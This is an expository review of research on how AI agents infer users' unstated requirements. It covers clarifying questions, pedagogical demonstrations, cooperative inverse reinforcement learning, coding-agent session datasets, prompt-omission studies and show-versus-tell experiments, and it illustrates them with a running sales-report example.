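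A question can gain a lot of information and still have little value. Suppose the agent also has no idea whether the user prefers blue or grey column headings. Asking would gain a full bit, more than the question about refunds, but would save almost nothing if the user barely cares. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, make this objection to methods that select questions by information gain alone. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses this distinction in a test, where a solver computes how much worse the plan could be if a fact stays hidden. Some of the hidden facts are controls that leave the plan unchanged.

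#### The cost of interrupting

When an agent interrupts with a question, the user has to read it, recall what the task was about, type an answer and then get back to whatever they were doing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites research on human–computer interaction in which the timing of an interruption affected the outcome of a task. A question that takes one minute to answer may use up ten if it comes in the middle of a client call, and then asking about the refund is no longer worthwhile. *BED-LLM* (2025) notes that the same mathematics covers retrieving a document or calling a tool, so before asking the user, an agent could look for an old file that distinguishes between the two rules.

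Sometimes acting and letting the user correct the result takes less time than asking first. Nguyen-Hien et al. compare the two options, and their method asks less often when corrections take little effort. If the colleague will look over the cleaned list anyway and can fix a wrong rule in two minutes, the expected loss from acting is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 minutes, which is less than the one minute a question would take.

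#### Where the beliefs come from

In a real task, the agent must work out the possible rules and their probabilities itself. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a language model propose a handful of possible intentions and score how well each fits the conversation. Dong and colleagues prompt the model to output the probabilities. Both methods simulate the user's replies and look only one question ahead, so they can undervalue a question that is useful only when combined with a second one.

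A more serious weakness is that the agent may not have considered the right rule. An agent that has considered only "drop refunds" gives that rule a probability of 1, so the formula assigns zero value to every question about it. The calculation helps when the agent is already considering more than one rule, but it does little to reveal unstated requirements the agent has not considered.

### Teaching and merely acting

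A user who means to teach chooses examples to help the learner, rather than applying a rule or picking at random as in the cases so far. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of cooking a chicken. A cook alone works efficiently, but a cook with a beginner watching might wash their hands conspicuously after touching the raw meat. Similarly, a random draw from the even numbers, with replacement, is as likely to produce {2, 2, 2} as {2, 18, 202}. A teacher would choose the second, because a beginner who saw the first would probably conclude that the concept was "the number 2".

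Two linked equations describe this:

P_learner(θ | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | θ) P(θ)

P_teacher(d | θ) ∝ P_learner(θ | d)^α

The learner uses Bayes' rule, with a likelihood that depends on how the teacher picks the example d. The teacher favours examples that would lead the learner to the right rule, and α (alpha) measures how strongly. At α = 0 the teacher picks at random. The learner's inference and the teacher's choice depend on each other, so Ham and colleagues start with a teacher who picks at random, work out what a learner would conclude, then work out which examples a teacher would pick for that learner, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

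In the archive, suppose 4 of the 10 refunds are under €50. That leaves 6 larger refunds and 36 small sales. A learner who expects random examples gives "drop refunds" 0.8 after seeing one of the four small refunds, and is certain after seeing any other row. A teacher with α = 1 now weights each row by the learner's belief in the right rule:

- To teach "drop refunds", each small refund has a weight of 0.8 and each larger refund a weight of 1. The weights add up to 9.2, so the chance of choosing our €40 refund is 0.8/9.2, or 8.7%.
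- To teach "drop rows under €50", each small refund has a weight of 0.2 and each small sale a weight of 1. The total is 36.8, so the chance is 0.2/36.8, or about 0.5%.

The first chance is 16 times the second. A learner who knows that the user is teaching can therefore raise the probability of "drop refunds" from 0.8 to 0.94, because a user who meant small rows would almost certainly have shown a small sale. Careful teaching also helps a learner who doesn't know that the user is teaching. A user who illustrated "drop rows under €50" at random would pick one of the four misleading refunds 10% of the time, while a teacher would do so only about 2% of the time.

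The inference goes wrong if the user wasn't teaching. Suppose the colleague had deleted the only row that either rule covered. The right probability is then 0.5 and the expected loss is 10 minutes. An agent that assumed teaching would estimate the loss at about 1.2 minutes and might decide that a question was hardly worth asking. Similarly, if the manager made an August sales report for the sales team rather than to teach an agent, the agent shouldn't infer much from which orders it includes.

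Good teaching examples aren't necessarily typical ones. Ham and colleagues use necklaces of ten beads, each containing three short patterns that a learner has to recover. The necklaces 0000000111 and 0001100011 both fit the three right patterns, but the first also fits 13 wrong combinations and the second fits 46. Their model ranks the first higher because it has fewer alternative readings. People asked to teach also choose different examples from people asked to do the task, though how well the model predicts their choices has to be tested by experiment.

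### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model teaching as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on. Neither is told to teach or learn, but they do so when it leads to a higher reward. The robot can ask questions, or try something and be corrected. It should serve the human's desires without adopting them, so if it learns that the human wants coffee in the morning, it should fetch coffee for the human and not want any itself.

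In their small example, the human first makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. The robot would then infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 in total. The human therefore loses 0.02 on the first two items but gains 4.1 on the items the robot makes.

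Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this game to prove that performing a task as well as possible is not always the best way to teach it. They conclude that designers should expect experienced users to depart from expert behaviour to get a point across. A user might leave an obvious example at the top of a spreadsheet or do a step slowly. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) later solved larger games of this kind in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In these games, the human still taught, and the robot still benefited from treating the human's behaviour as teaching.

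The best solution assumes that the two sides can agree on a strategy beforehand, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program the human. In practice, the sales manager may be teaching while the agent expects ordinary work, or working normally while the agent looks for hidden lessons.

### What behaviour cannot settle

#### Many goals explain the same behaviour

The two rules about refunds are an example of a general problem. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) describes a key difficulty, which is that many reward functions fit any given behaviour, even when the behaviour is optimal and the learner has seen all of it. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because no action could then be a mistake. Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour outscores the alternatives by the widest margin.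 This gives the program a single answer, but the program still can't determine whether the colleague meant refunds or small rows when both rules lead to the same deletion.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. More varied evidence can reduce the rest. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that, under a standard model of slightly random behaviour, demonstrations in sufficiently different environments can help to identify the reward. In the example, if October's list contained a €300 refund and a €12 sale, what the user did with those two rows would distinguish the rules, whereas another ten months of lists with a single €40 refund would not.

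#### Preferences and mistakes

Suppose last month's report contains one returned order. The manager may have wanted it there or missed it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that a learner cannot settle this kind of question from behaviour alone, however much of it the learner sees.

They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. The learner sees only the result, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The deletion of the €40 refund fits at least three descriptions:

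- The colleague wants refunds gone and acts sensibly.
- The colleague wants refunds kept and always does the opposite of what would achieve it.
- The colleague has no preference and deletes such rows out of blind habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a learner can't single out the first description by preferring simpler ones. They measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The second description needs only two extra minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planner, so it is about as simple as the first. The third can be simpler than a realistic account of a person because it leaves out both the preferences and the biases. Their argument depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, a term they admit nobody has managed to define.

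They conclude that the learner needs *normative assumptions* about what people want or how they go wrong, which observation can't supply. Without any, an agent can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one. In practice, such assumptions are easy to find. People judge each other's mistakes all the time and often agree, and a language model has presumably learned many of the same judgements from text. A sensible agent won't conclude that the colleague likes giving refunds. Cases like the single return in last month's report are harder, because two reasonable people could disagree about them.

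A wrong assumption can also be worse than none. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), it is well known that the standard models of human behaviour are wrong in most applications. An agent can be wrong about which options the person had. If the colleague was looking at a filtered view that hid the €300 refund, they did not choose to leave it in, and the agent that lowered "drop refunds" to 5% has learned something false. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse goal than a designer could have written by hand.

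### What words add, and what demonstrations add

Words can cover cases that haven't come up. "Never send this to the distributors" applies even if no past report shows the manager considering and rejecting that option. Words can set the scope of a rule ("only this quarter"), give the reason for it, or identify an earlier action as a mistake. They can also distinguish between rules that have agreed in every case so far. When the €40 refund was the only row that either rule covered, deleting it gave 0 bits of information about which rule was meant, while the words "drop refunds" would have given a full bit.

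Armstrong and Mindermann's argument technically applies to words too, because speaking is behaviour. The learner has to assume that the user means what they say and knows what they want, but that is usually much safer than guessing why somebody deleted a row.

Demonstrations show how words apply. "Drop refunds" leaves open whether a credit note or a partial refund counts, and a few deleted rows can show which of these this user counts as refunds. Demonstrations can also convey tacit requirements, such as how long the manager will chase a missing invoice before giving up, and they carry details that nobody thought worth mentioning. Jeon and colleagues describe a robot that finds an untrodden carpet beside a paved path and infers that people have been avoiding the carpet. An agent could similarly infer the rule on returns from August's files.

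The best signal also depends on what the learner already knows. In Jeon and colleagues' simulations, a robot that chose its feedback by information gain did best by requesting demonstrations at first, when it knew little, and comparisons between two options later, to settle the details. For the euro list, that would mean asking for one cleaned file at the start and occasionally asking about a particular row later. The robot didn't account for how long each kind of feedback takes a person to give, and a cleaned file takes much longer than a yes or no.

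## What users leave out of their requests, and whether longer prompts help

Most of what researchers know about real requests to agents comes from programmers, whose tools can save a whole conversation with the code it produced. A team at Stanford University maintains the main public collection, *SWE-chat*. Its sessions come from developers who logged their work with coding agents using Entire.io, an open-source tool, and published the logs with their code on GitHub. By September 2026 it held almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users, with more than 229,000 user messages. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code.

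Users asked the agents to do many kinds of work. The most common specific request was to explain existing code (18% of messages), ahead of writing new code (12%). In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote nearly all the code that went into the project.

The opening requests tend to be informal. Kim and colleagues studied 718 of them from an earlier release and found that the usual style was a casual order in a confident tone. Because of that tone, an agent that reads "prepare the monthly sales report" gets no hint that the manager might be unsure about anything or have left something out.

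### What users add later

In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or pushed back on its work in about half of all turns. *SWE-chat* sorts the pushback into corrections ("you changed the wrong file"), rejections ("undo that") and reports that something doesn't work ("I get a 404 now").

Only some of this pushback concerns unstated requirements. Some users are reporting bugs, such as a crash, and others are repeating a requirement they already gave the agent, as in "I said X not Y." The figure is also rough, because a language model sorted the messages. In a check on 100 messages, it agreed with human judges 79 times on whether a message was pushback at all.

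*SWE-chat* also classifies how users behave over a whole session. The most common type is the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal and precisely corrects how the agent carries it out. Users who changed the goal were much rarer, at 5% to 8% of sessions depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. This suggests that programmers more often forget requirements, or can't state them until they see them violated, than decide what they want partway through. The evidence is weak, though, because a user who forms preferences while looking at a draft could also sound like a nitpicker.

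Some agents can show the user a plan before they change anything, and users often interrupted at that point. The tool call that ends the planning stage made up 0.1% of all tool calls, but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. A plan may remind users of requirements they forgot to mention, before the agent has done any work that would need to be undone. Users may also interrupt because they dislike the plan.

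These users are early adopters with public code, so they aren't typical of everyone who works with agents. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own project. The dataset lacks most sessions in which the user gave up and threw the work away. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) adds 14,789 sessions from another logging tool, but those also come from public GitHub projects. Nobody has published a comparable collection for sales managers. Their agents may have fewer written records to consult, and the agents' mistakes don't make a program crash.

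### How often the first request is incomplete

Liu and colleagues randomly sampled 100 *SWE-chat* sessions, which averaged 17 user messages each. Human annotators marked an opening request as incomplete if the user first mentioned an important requirement about scope, implementation, checking or delivery in a later message. They marked 56% of the opening requests as incomplete. With only 100 sessions, sampling error alone is about ten percentage points in either direction.

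For the incomplete requests, the annotators then read the later messages, setting aside replies such as "continue" and "yes". They judged that the agent could reasonably have inferred 52% of the requirements in the remaining messages before the user stated them, which is the figure mentioned earlier.

A careful agent could have found at most 52% of the requirements before starting. The paper's abstract says that the agent could have inferred this 52% "from the project", but the annotators counted everything in the session up to that point, including errors and results that the agent's own work had produced. For example, if the agent's draft shows negative sales for the northern region, anyone can infer that something is wrong with the returns, but only after the agent has done the work. The annotation doesn't show how much lower than 52% the share of requirements that could be found before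 starting might be.

Hindsight probably raises the figure as well. An annotator who knows that the user later asked to exclude returns will notice the forty ledger rows marked "return". The same ledger may contain rows marked "gift", "priority" and "split shipment", which would have looked equally important if the user had mentioned them. An agent that acted on every such sign would meet more unstated requirements, but it would also add a lot that nobody wanted, and the annotation doesn't count those false alarms. A fairer test would stop the session just before each new requirement, ask annotators to write down what they think is missing, and compare their lists with what the user then said.

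The 56% could be too high or too low. A user who sees a working page and asks for a dark version may be starting a new task, in which case the first request wasn't incomplete. But the annotators couldn't count requirements that nobody had noticed.

### How often agents ask and users interrupt

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy covers far more sessions but in much less detail. In 500,000 Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest ones.

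Users interrupted the agent more as they gained experience, from 5% of turns for people with about 10 sessions to around 9% for more experienced users. They also let it act without approval more often, in roughly 20% of sessions for newcomers and more than 40% for people with 750 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that people stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead, which means that experienced users rely more on corrective feedback.

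Claude Code stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request in only 13% of cases. It more often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%) or to ask for diagnostic information or test results (21%). Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and only 5% of interruptions changed the requirements. Claude itself classified these reasons, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from checking the conversations by hand.

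*SWE-chat* found the opposite, with users interrupting Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and the agent asking for clarification in about 3%. The Stanford team calls the difference surprising and doesn't resolve it. The two studies cover different users and mostly different months. They may also count questions differently, since *SWE-chat* seems to count only uses of a built-in question tool, which would miss questions the agent types at the end of an ordinary reply.

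The 3% figure counts turns, while the 56% figure for incomplete requests counts sessions, so comparing them doesn't show that agents almost never ask when they should. *SWE-chat* sessions average about 13 user messages, so if questions were spread evenly, roughly a third of sessions would contain at least one. Those may not be the sessions that need a question. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask about things that don't matter.

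### Which omissions a model fills in

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured the effect of omissions by stating some requirements in a prompt and leaving out others. They studied prompts that a developer writes once for an application with many users, where omissions are more serious than in a single chat. The tasks were explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions.

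The researchers compiled 20 requirements for each of these tasks. A language model extracted some from published prompts, proposed others based on possible failures, and identified the rest from mistakes in smaller models' output. The researchers removed duplicates and anything too specific, and three people chose the requirements they considered important. For each one, the researchers built an automatic check, either a short program or a language model following a written plan. These checks agreed with human judgement 95.6% of the time.

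Each test prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements, rotated so that every requirement was stated in some prompts and left out of others. Models met a requirement less often when the prompt left it out, by 22.6 percentage points on average. An unstated requirement counted as guessed if the model met it in at least 98% of its outputs, which happened in 41.1% of cases. Under this strict threshold, a model that mentioned the weather for nine trips out of ten would not count as having guessed that requirement.

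Models were best at guessing requirements about format, such as starting with a summary (70.7%), and worst at guessing those that apply only under some condition, such as warning travellers about bad weather (22.9%). The rule on returns in the sales report is conditional, because it makes no difference in a month without returns.

The 41.1% probably overstates how well an agent would do in a particular office. A language model helped to produce all the requirements, and the researchers dropped the very specific ones, so the list contains nothing like "use the finance department's ledger". The search for mistakes has the opposite effect, because it was designed to find things that small models had missed.

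People don't seem to know which requirements they need to write down. Models reliably met 65.2% of the requirements taken from published prompts even when the prompt left them out. The prompt writers had included instructions for things the model would have done anyway, though they may have had a reason to.

#### Guesses that change with the model

A model that correctly guesses an unstated requirement may stop doing so when the model or the prompt changes. Yang and colleagues compared versions within the same model family and found that compliance fell by more than 20% after an update for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. For example, product descriptions became 48% less likely to be easy to skim between the May and August 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. When the rest of the prompt changed, compliance also varied more than twice as much for unstated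 requirements as for stated ones.

The doubled risk is still small for any single requirement, but nobody is looking out for the change. A manager who never wrote "leave out test orders", because the agent always left them out, has no reason to check for them after an update.

Yang and colleagues also calculate how many outputs somebody would have to inspect to discover an unstated requirement by seeing a violation. Let p be the chance that one output reveals it, which is the chance that the requirement applies, times the chance that the model violates it, times the chance that the person notices. To discover it with probability s, the person needs

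N = log(1 − s) / log(1 − p)

outputs. Suppose partial returns occur in one month out of five, the agent gets them wrong half the time and the manager always notices. Then p is 0.1, and a 95% chance of discovering the problem takes 29 reports, or nearly two and a half years. If the manager notices only half the errors, it takes almost five years.

### What happens as the prompt gets longer

Writing down every requirement can make models less likely to meet each one. Yang and colleagues tested prompts that stated 1, 5, 10 or 19 of the 20 requirements. When a prompt stated only one, models met it 98.7% of the time. When it stated 19, GPT-4o met each of them 85.0% of the time on average, and Llama 3.3, a smaller model from Meta, 79.7%.

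Some losses came from conflicting instructions. For example, making a product description easy to skim can conflict with other rules about its format. Other losses had no obvious cause. GPT-4o's compliance with a request to use analogies and examples fell by 81.3 percentage points in the longer prompts. The researchers attribute this to models missing some instructions when there are many.

Small failure rates add up when the user needs every requirement met, as with the six requirements of the sales report. If a model met each of 19 requirements 98.7% of the time, independently, it would meet all of them in 78% of its outputs. At 85.0%, it would meet all of them in about 5%. Real failures aren't independent, so the true figure may be higher, but most outputs would still miss at least one requirement.

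Stating more requirements usually still increases the total number met, even though each addition makes the others slightly less likely to be met. Suppose a model meets unstated requirements 70% of the time. A prompt that states one of the 20 requirements would then get about 14 of them met on average, and a prompt that states 19 would get about 17. The sales manager's six requirements are also well short of 19.

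Yang and colleagues then built two optimisers to improve the long prompts. These programs test variations of a prompt and keep the best. One rewrites the text using feedback on each requirement, and it raised compliance by 5.8 percentage points over the prompts with 19 requirements. The other only chooses which requirements to state. It raised compliance by 3.8 points and shortened the prompts by more than 40%, because it could leave out what the model did by default. The overall gain of 4.8% that the paper reports is the average of the two. Standard optimisers, which had no feedback on individual requirements, helped on two tasks and slightly hurt results on the third.

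These gains are modest and uneven. The researchers measured them only on Llama 3.3, and for travel advice both optimisers gained less than one point. The optimisers also need a list of all the requirements, with an automatic check for each. A manager with such a list would already have closed most of the specification gap, and if the list doesn't mention the distributors, an optimiser can't add them.

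### Can people learn to write better requests?

Training might help people include more of the right information in a request. In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, Ma, Peng and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 30 people new to prompting. One group practised stating requirements, with automatic feedback on what was missing or unclear. The other had conventional training in prompt engineering, which tends to emphasise techniques such as giving the model a role or telling it to think step by step.

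Before and after the training, participants wrote prompts for small applications such as a travel adviser. Using a list of features each application needed, the researchers scored whether the prompt asked for them and whether the model's output had them. Scores rose by 20% in the group that had practised requirements and by 1% in the other. The two kinds of score were strongly correlated, so participants who wrote better requirements generally got better output.

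The participants had an advantage over the sales manager because they could find the requirements in sample conversations with the finished application and then put them into words. The sales manager has to remember the requirements without such examples, which is a different skill. The training also gave one group practice at much the same task that the researchers then scored, which favours that group. Even so, the near-zero gain from conventional training suggests that general advice on prompting does little to make people's requirements more complete.

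### Will better models solve the problem?

Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and o3-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, all of which later models have far surpassed. A current model would probably guess more of the requirements that users omit, lose track of fewer that they state, and cope with much longer prompts. But completing a task also depends on the user knowing what to write, and progress in models affects guessing, following instructions and users' knowledge differently.

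The optimists have their best case on following instructions. The drop from 98.7% to 85.0% was for GPT-4o in 2024, and it may not hold for a model from 2026. But a better model can't remove conflicts between requirements. If the manager wants a one-page report with a line for every product, and the products don't fit on one page, even the best model has to break one of the requirements, and it needs to know which one the manager cares about less.

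Models improve more slowly at guessing unstated requirements. In Yang and colleagues' tests, o3-mini guessed 44.7% of them, about a fifth more than Llama 3.3. Unlike the models in that experiment, an agent can also look things up, so it needn't guess about the ledger. Yet in Liu and colleagues' own benchmark, where the project contains evidence for every requirement, success rates for eight frontier models of 2026 were still 53 to 67 percentage points lower with a partial instruction than with a full one. A new model may also guess differently from the old one, even if it guesses better overall.

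Users still have to state their requirements when they use a better model. Ma and colleagues checked this by running their participants' prompts on o3-mini as well as GPT-4o. The newer model's output reflected the stated requirements more closely, so an omission mattered at least as much as before. A popular optimiser improved the prompts, but those from the group with conventional training still fell short of those from the group that had practised writing requirements. A longer prompt helps only if it adds information the model lacked, and a manager could write two pages about tone and layout without mentioning the distributors.

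Short requests can be reasonable, since correcting a result can take less time than specifying it beforehand. Some of the pushback in *SWE-chat* may come from users who prefer to add details after seeing a first result.

Models could also help people work out what to write. Yang and colleagues collected requirements by having a model propose many and people pick those that matter. This would work for a single user too, because recognising a requirement is easier than recalling it. A manager skimming such a list might see "Is anything in this report confidential?" and remember the distributors.

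## Experiments in which people teach people by showing or telling

A manager who can't think of anything more to write could show the agent the work instead. Psychologists have compared showing with telling in experiments where people teach other people. The experiments use small games with made-up rules, so the researchers know exactly what the teacher has to convey and can check how much of it the learner picked up.

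### Simple and complex rules

In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) paired up strangers online. The learner in each pair steered a figure around a screen with a cluster of five objects in each corner. The objects were blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow. Collecting one won or lost a point, but only the teacher could see which. In each of ten rounds, the learner had 30 seconds to look and 8 seconds to collect objects while the teacher watched. Then the teacher either typed messages, which the learner couldn't answer, or replayed the round while the learner watched. At the end, the learner had to say what each of the eight kinds of object was worth.

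The simplest rule used one feature, for instance that blue objects win and pink ones lose. A harder rule combined two, so that solid pink and hollow blue objects won, and the hardest depended on all three. The shortest logical formulas for these rules have 1, 4 and 6 terms, which is a standard measure of a rule's complexity.

In the first experiment, with 416 people, learners who received messages learned more of the rule than learners who watched demonstrations, and the gap grew with the rule's complexity. The regression coefficients are 0.38 for teaching method (telling coded as +1, showing as −1), −0.29 for complexity and 0.11 for their interaction, all with p < 0.001. They imply that telling multiplied the odds of a right answer (right answers per wrong answer), compared with showing, by about 1.2 for the simplest rule, 2.3 for the middle one and 3.6 for the hardest. If learners who were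 shown the hardest rule got 70% of the answers right, learners who were told it would get about 89%. These factors are approximate because the regression assumes that the gap grows steadily with complexity.

Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to infer simpler rules than the true ones. Someone who sees the teacher collect mostly triangles may conclude that only shape matters, when colour and fill matter too. The statistical evidence for this difference between the methods is weak (p = 0.045), and teachers using either method struggled with the hardest rule. Some teachers may also have simplified the rule on purpose, since a rough rule can still earn plenty of points.

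An agent that learns from August's report could make the same mistake. Suppose the manager leaves out returned orders unless a replacement went out in the same month. If August had only one returned order with a same-month replacement, the rule "leave out returns" fits nearly everything in the file, and the agent may treat the exception as an error.

### Telling without shared words

Most teachers who typed messages named features, as in "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes", which may explain why telling worked so well. For the second experiment, with 568 people, Sumers and colleagues dropped the hardest rule and hid shape, colour and fill from half of the teachers. These teachers still saw which objects won and lost, and the learners' screens were the same as before.

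This made telling much less effective but barely affected showing (interaction coefficient 0.34, t = 6.90, p < 0.001). Without features to name, teachers referred to particular objects, with messages like "top left the top 2 are negative". Such a message can be accurate in one round but useless in the next, when other objects are in the top left. Learners taught this way mostly worked out the simplest rule eventually, but so slowly that their total scores were lower than those of learners who watched demonstrations.

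The demonstrators did not have to name anything. In both conditions, they mostly just played well, and 75% of their replays earned the highest possible score. Showing was robust but not always effective. It taught the rule that combined two features poorly, whether or not the teacher could see those features.

The chat logs showed that several of the teachers who lost the features hadn't understood that the learner saw something different, but the result held without them. It also held in a follow-up with a more orderly layout, which made it easier to identify an object in words.

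Words therefore helped when the teacher could name what the rule depended on and the learner could see it. A manager can easily break the second condition. If the manager marks test orders in yellow in a private spreadsheet, an agent whose ledger has no colours can't follow "skip the yellow ones". "Skip rows 12, 40 and 41" works for only one month. A manager who recognises test orders but can't say how is in a similar position to the teachers without features. Examples should work better for that manager, but the agent may infer too simple a rule if the judgement combines several features.

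With the two-feature rule, people who taught by showing rated the game easy, while their learners rated it hard. That may be acceptable to a manager, because an agent's effort matters less than the manager's own. The manager would still need to check that the agent inferred the right rule.

### The same score from different knowledge

An earlier game by Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, used a rule with gradations. Circles won points, squares lost them and triangles were worth nothing, while colour determined how many points a circle or square was worth. Half of the teachers saw the shapes and colours as well as the points, and half saw only the points. The final scores averaged as follows, out of a possible 186:

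| How the teacher taught | Teacher saw shapes, colours and points | Teacher saw only points |
|---|---|---|
| By chat | 100 | 59 |
| By demonstration | 98 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher also averaged 59, so on average, messages from a teacher who couldn't see the shapes and colours didn't help.

When the teacher could see everything, showing and telling worked equally well, which seems to conflict with the later study. Measuring learning by points probably explains some of the difference, because a learner who has grasped only "take the circles" already earns a lot of them. Sumers and colleagues also used the last three rounds to estimate what each learner thought the objects were worth. Learners who had watched demonstrations valued circles in general more highly, but only those who had received messages from a teacher with the full view gave the most valuable kind of circle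 its proper weight.

Demonstrations conveyed more of the outline and less of the detail. That is enough in a game where points add up, but the sales report fails if it misses a single requirement.

Telling also left out useful information. Although the point values were on the screen, many teachers with the full view immediately described the most valuable objects but mentioned late, or never, that triangles were worthless.

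### Showing a task and merely doing it

The demonstrators in these games mostly played as if nobody needed to learn from them. In *Showing versus Doing*, first published in 2016, Ho and colleagues tested whether people act differently when asked to demonstrate a task.

In the first experiment, people moved across a grid to one of three goals. On average, those who had to show a partner which goal was right took a path that ruled out the others early 1.82 times out of 3, while those who only had to reach the goal did so 1.05 times.

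The second experiment used a grid of coloured tiles. Stepping on each of three colours was either safe or lost the player two points, and a yellow tile ended the round with a reward. People who were just doing the task took an efficient route. People who were showing it wandered across several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain ones were available, and went back and forth between two safe colours. They returned to a tile they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for people just doing the task. They won just as many points, although their detours took extra time.

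The learner in the 2016 paper was a standard program for inverse reinforcement learning, which recovered the values of the tiles more accurately from the showing than from the doing. Human learners followed in Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*. They played the 464 recordings to new participants, who judged whether each colour was safe. The odds of a right answer were about 1.5 times as high when the person in the recording had been showing the task. Half of the participants also read that their partner was trying to teach them, which raised the odds by a factor of only 1.14. (The paper calls these increases in accuracy, but they come from a logistic regression, so they are ratios of odds.)

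*Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) added a test with green tiles that could throw the player over the next tile. The learner had to judge whether the tiles usually worked or usually failed in that round. People who were showing jumped more often, even where a failed jump would lose them ten points. A learner who sees someone take that risk can infer that the person expects the jump to work. Showing more than doubled the learners' odds of a right answer, while telling learners that they were being taught made no detectable difference.

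So nearly all of the benefit came from what the demonstrator did. A manager's careful demonstration may therefore help even an agent that doesn't know the manager took care over it. The manager could deliberately include a return and a test order in the recording, or open the address list and remove the distributors on screen.

It is less clear that managers would do this unprompted. In the 2020 game, Sumers and colleagues told teachers that their own points wouldn't count, so they were free to collect a bad object to show the learner something. Most still played for the highest score. They had eight seconds per round, while some people in the tile experiment took more than 25 steps. Time pressure may explain the difference, though nobody has tested this. A manager who records the report between two meetings is probably more like the hurried teachers in the 2020 game.

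### Should the learner assume it is being taught?

A learner that wrongly assumes it is being taught becomes too confident, as with the deleted refund. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask whether a robot does worse when it makes this mistake or the opposite one, treating a teacher as someone who is just doing the task.

They prove that mistaking teaching for doing is never worse than mistaking doing for teaching. Let U be how well the person and the robot do together. Then

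U(teaches, assumes teaching) ≥ U(teaches, assumes doing) ≥ U(does, assumes doing) ≥ U(does, assumes teaching)

The outer two inequalities hold because a robot with the right assumption about the person responds at least as well as one with the wrong assumption. The middle one holds because, when a robot assumes the person is only doing the task, a teacher by definition helps the robot at least as much as someone who ignores it.

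They then tested this on the human demonstrations from the coloured tiles. As the proof predicts, the program that assumed teaching did badly with people who were just doing the task. More surprisingly, it did slightly worse than the literal program even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not significant. Milli and Dragan suspect that people differ in how much they teach, and found some support for this. Their program relied on one model of teaching, and a better one might infer more from the same demonstrations. They warn, however, that a model that predicts people's actions better doesn't necessarily lead to better inferences from those actions.

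An agent should therefore probably read August's report as ordinary work unless the manager says otherwise.

### Neural networks that invent their own words

Telling may depend on shared words, but experiments with people can't test whether it loses its advantage without them, because people always bring some language with them. Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023) therefore used small neural networks as both teacher and student in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*.

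The teacher knew how many points each colour and shape was worth, and the student had to pick the best of three objects. One kind of teacher sent ten symbols from a vocabulary of 80. The symbols had no meaning at the start. The other kind sent two examples, each showing three objects and which one was best. Yu and colleagues trained each teacher and student together on 128,000 games, then tested them on sets of point values they hadn't seen.

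Showing worked better than telling in the simplest setting, with three colours and three shapes. As the number of colours and shapes rose to six, showing became less effective, while telling stayed effective and became the better method. The number of possible examples grows very quickly with each added colour and shape, but a summary such as "red is good" stays short.

The result for the simplest setting may partly reflect limited training. Three colours and three shapes allow only 3! × 3! = 36 ways to assign the points, compared with 518,400 for six of each, and the networks trained on about 29 of the 36. With symbols, they did well on the assignments they had trained on and poorly on the rest, so their private language hadn't generalised. But showing didn't always work better when training was limited. In another test, the teachers saw only 5% of the assignments in training. Students who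 learned from examples then did no better than chance, while those who learned from symbols still beat chance, even though their teacher used only two different messages.

Two messages are too few to list the values for every assignment, so they must have worked as rough generalisations. This suggests that telling can convey general rules even without an inherited vocabulary, given enough practice. A manager won't play 128,000 rounds with an agent, but the two already share a language. The predicted advantage of showing in simple tasks may therefore not apply to them. It didn't appear among the people in the 2023 experiment either, where telling was at least as good as showing with the simplest rule.

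### From the games to a sales report

The finding about shared words should carry over best to agents, because an agent can't follow a description of something it can't see. The advantage of words for complex rules will probably matter too, since exceptions such as the one for replacements are awkward to convey through a few examples.

Real requests are often incomplete because people forget to state a requirement, but the teachers in these games had the point values on the screen or in their instructions, so they didn't have to remember the rule. A manager who forgets to say that a monthly report should exclude returns will still filter them out by habit while recording the task. The experiments therefore probably understate how much showing helps with forgotten requirements. They also understate the time it takes, because a replay took eight seconds and a monthly report takes much longer.

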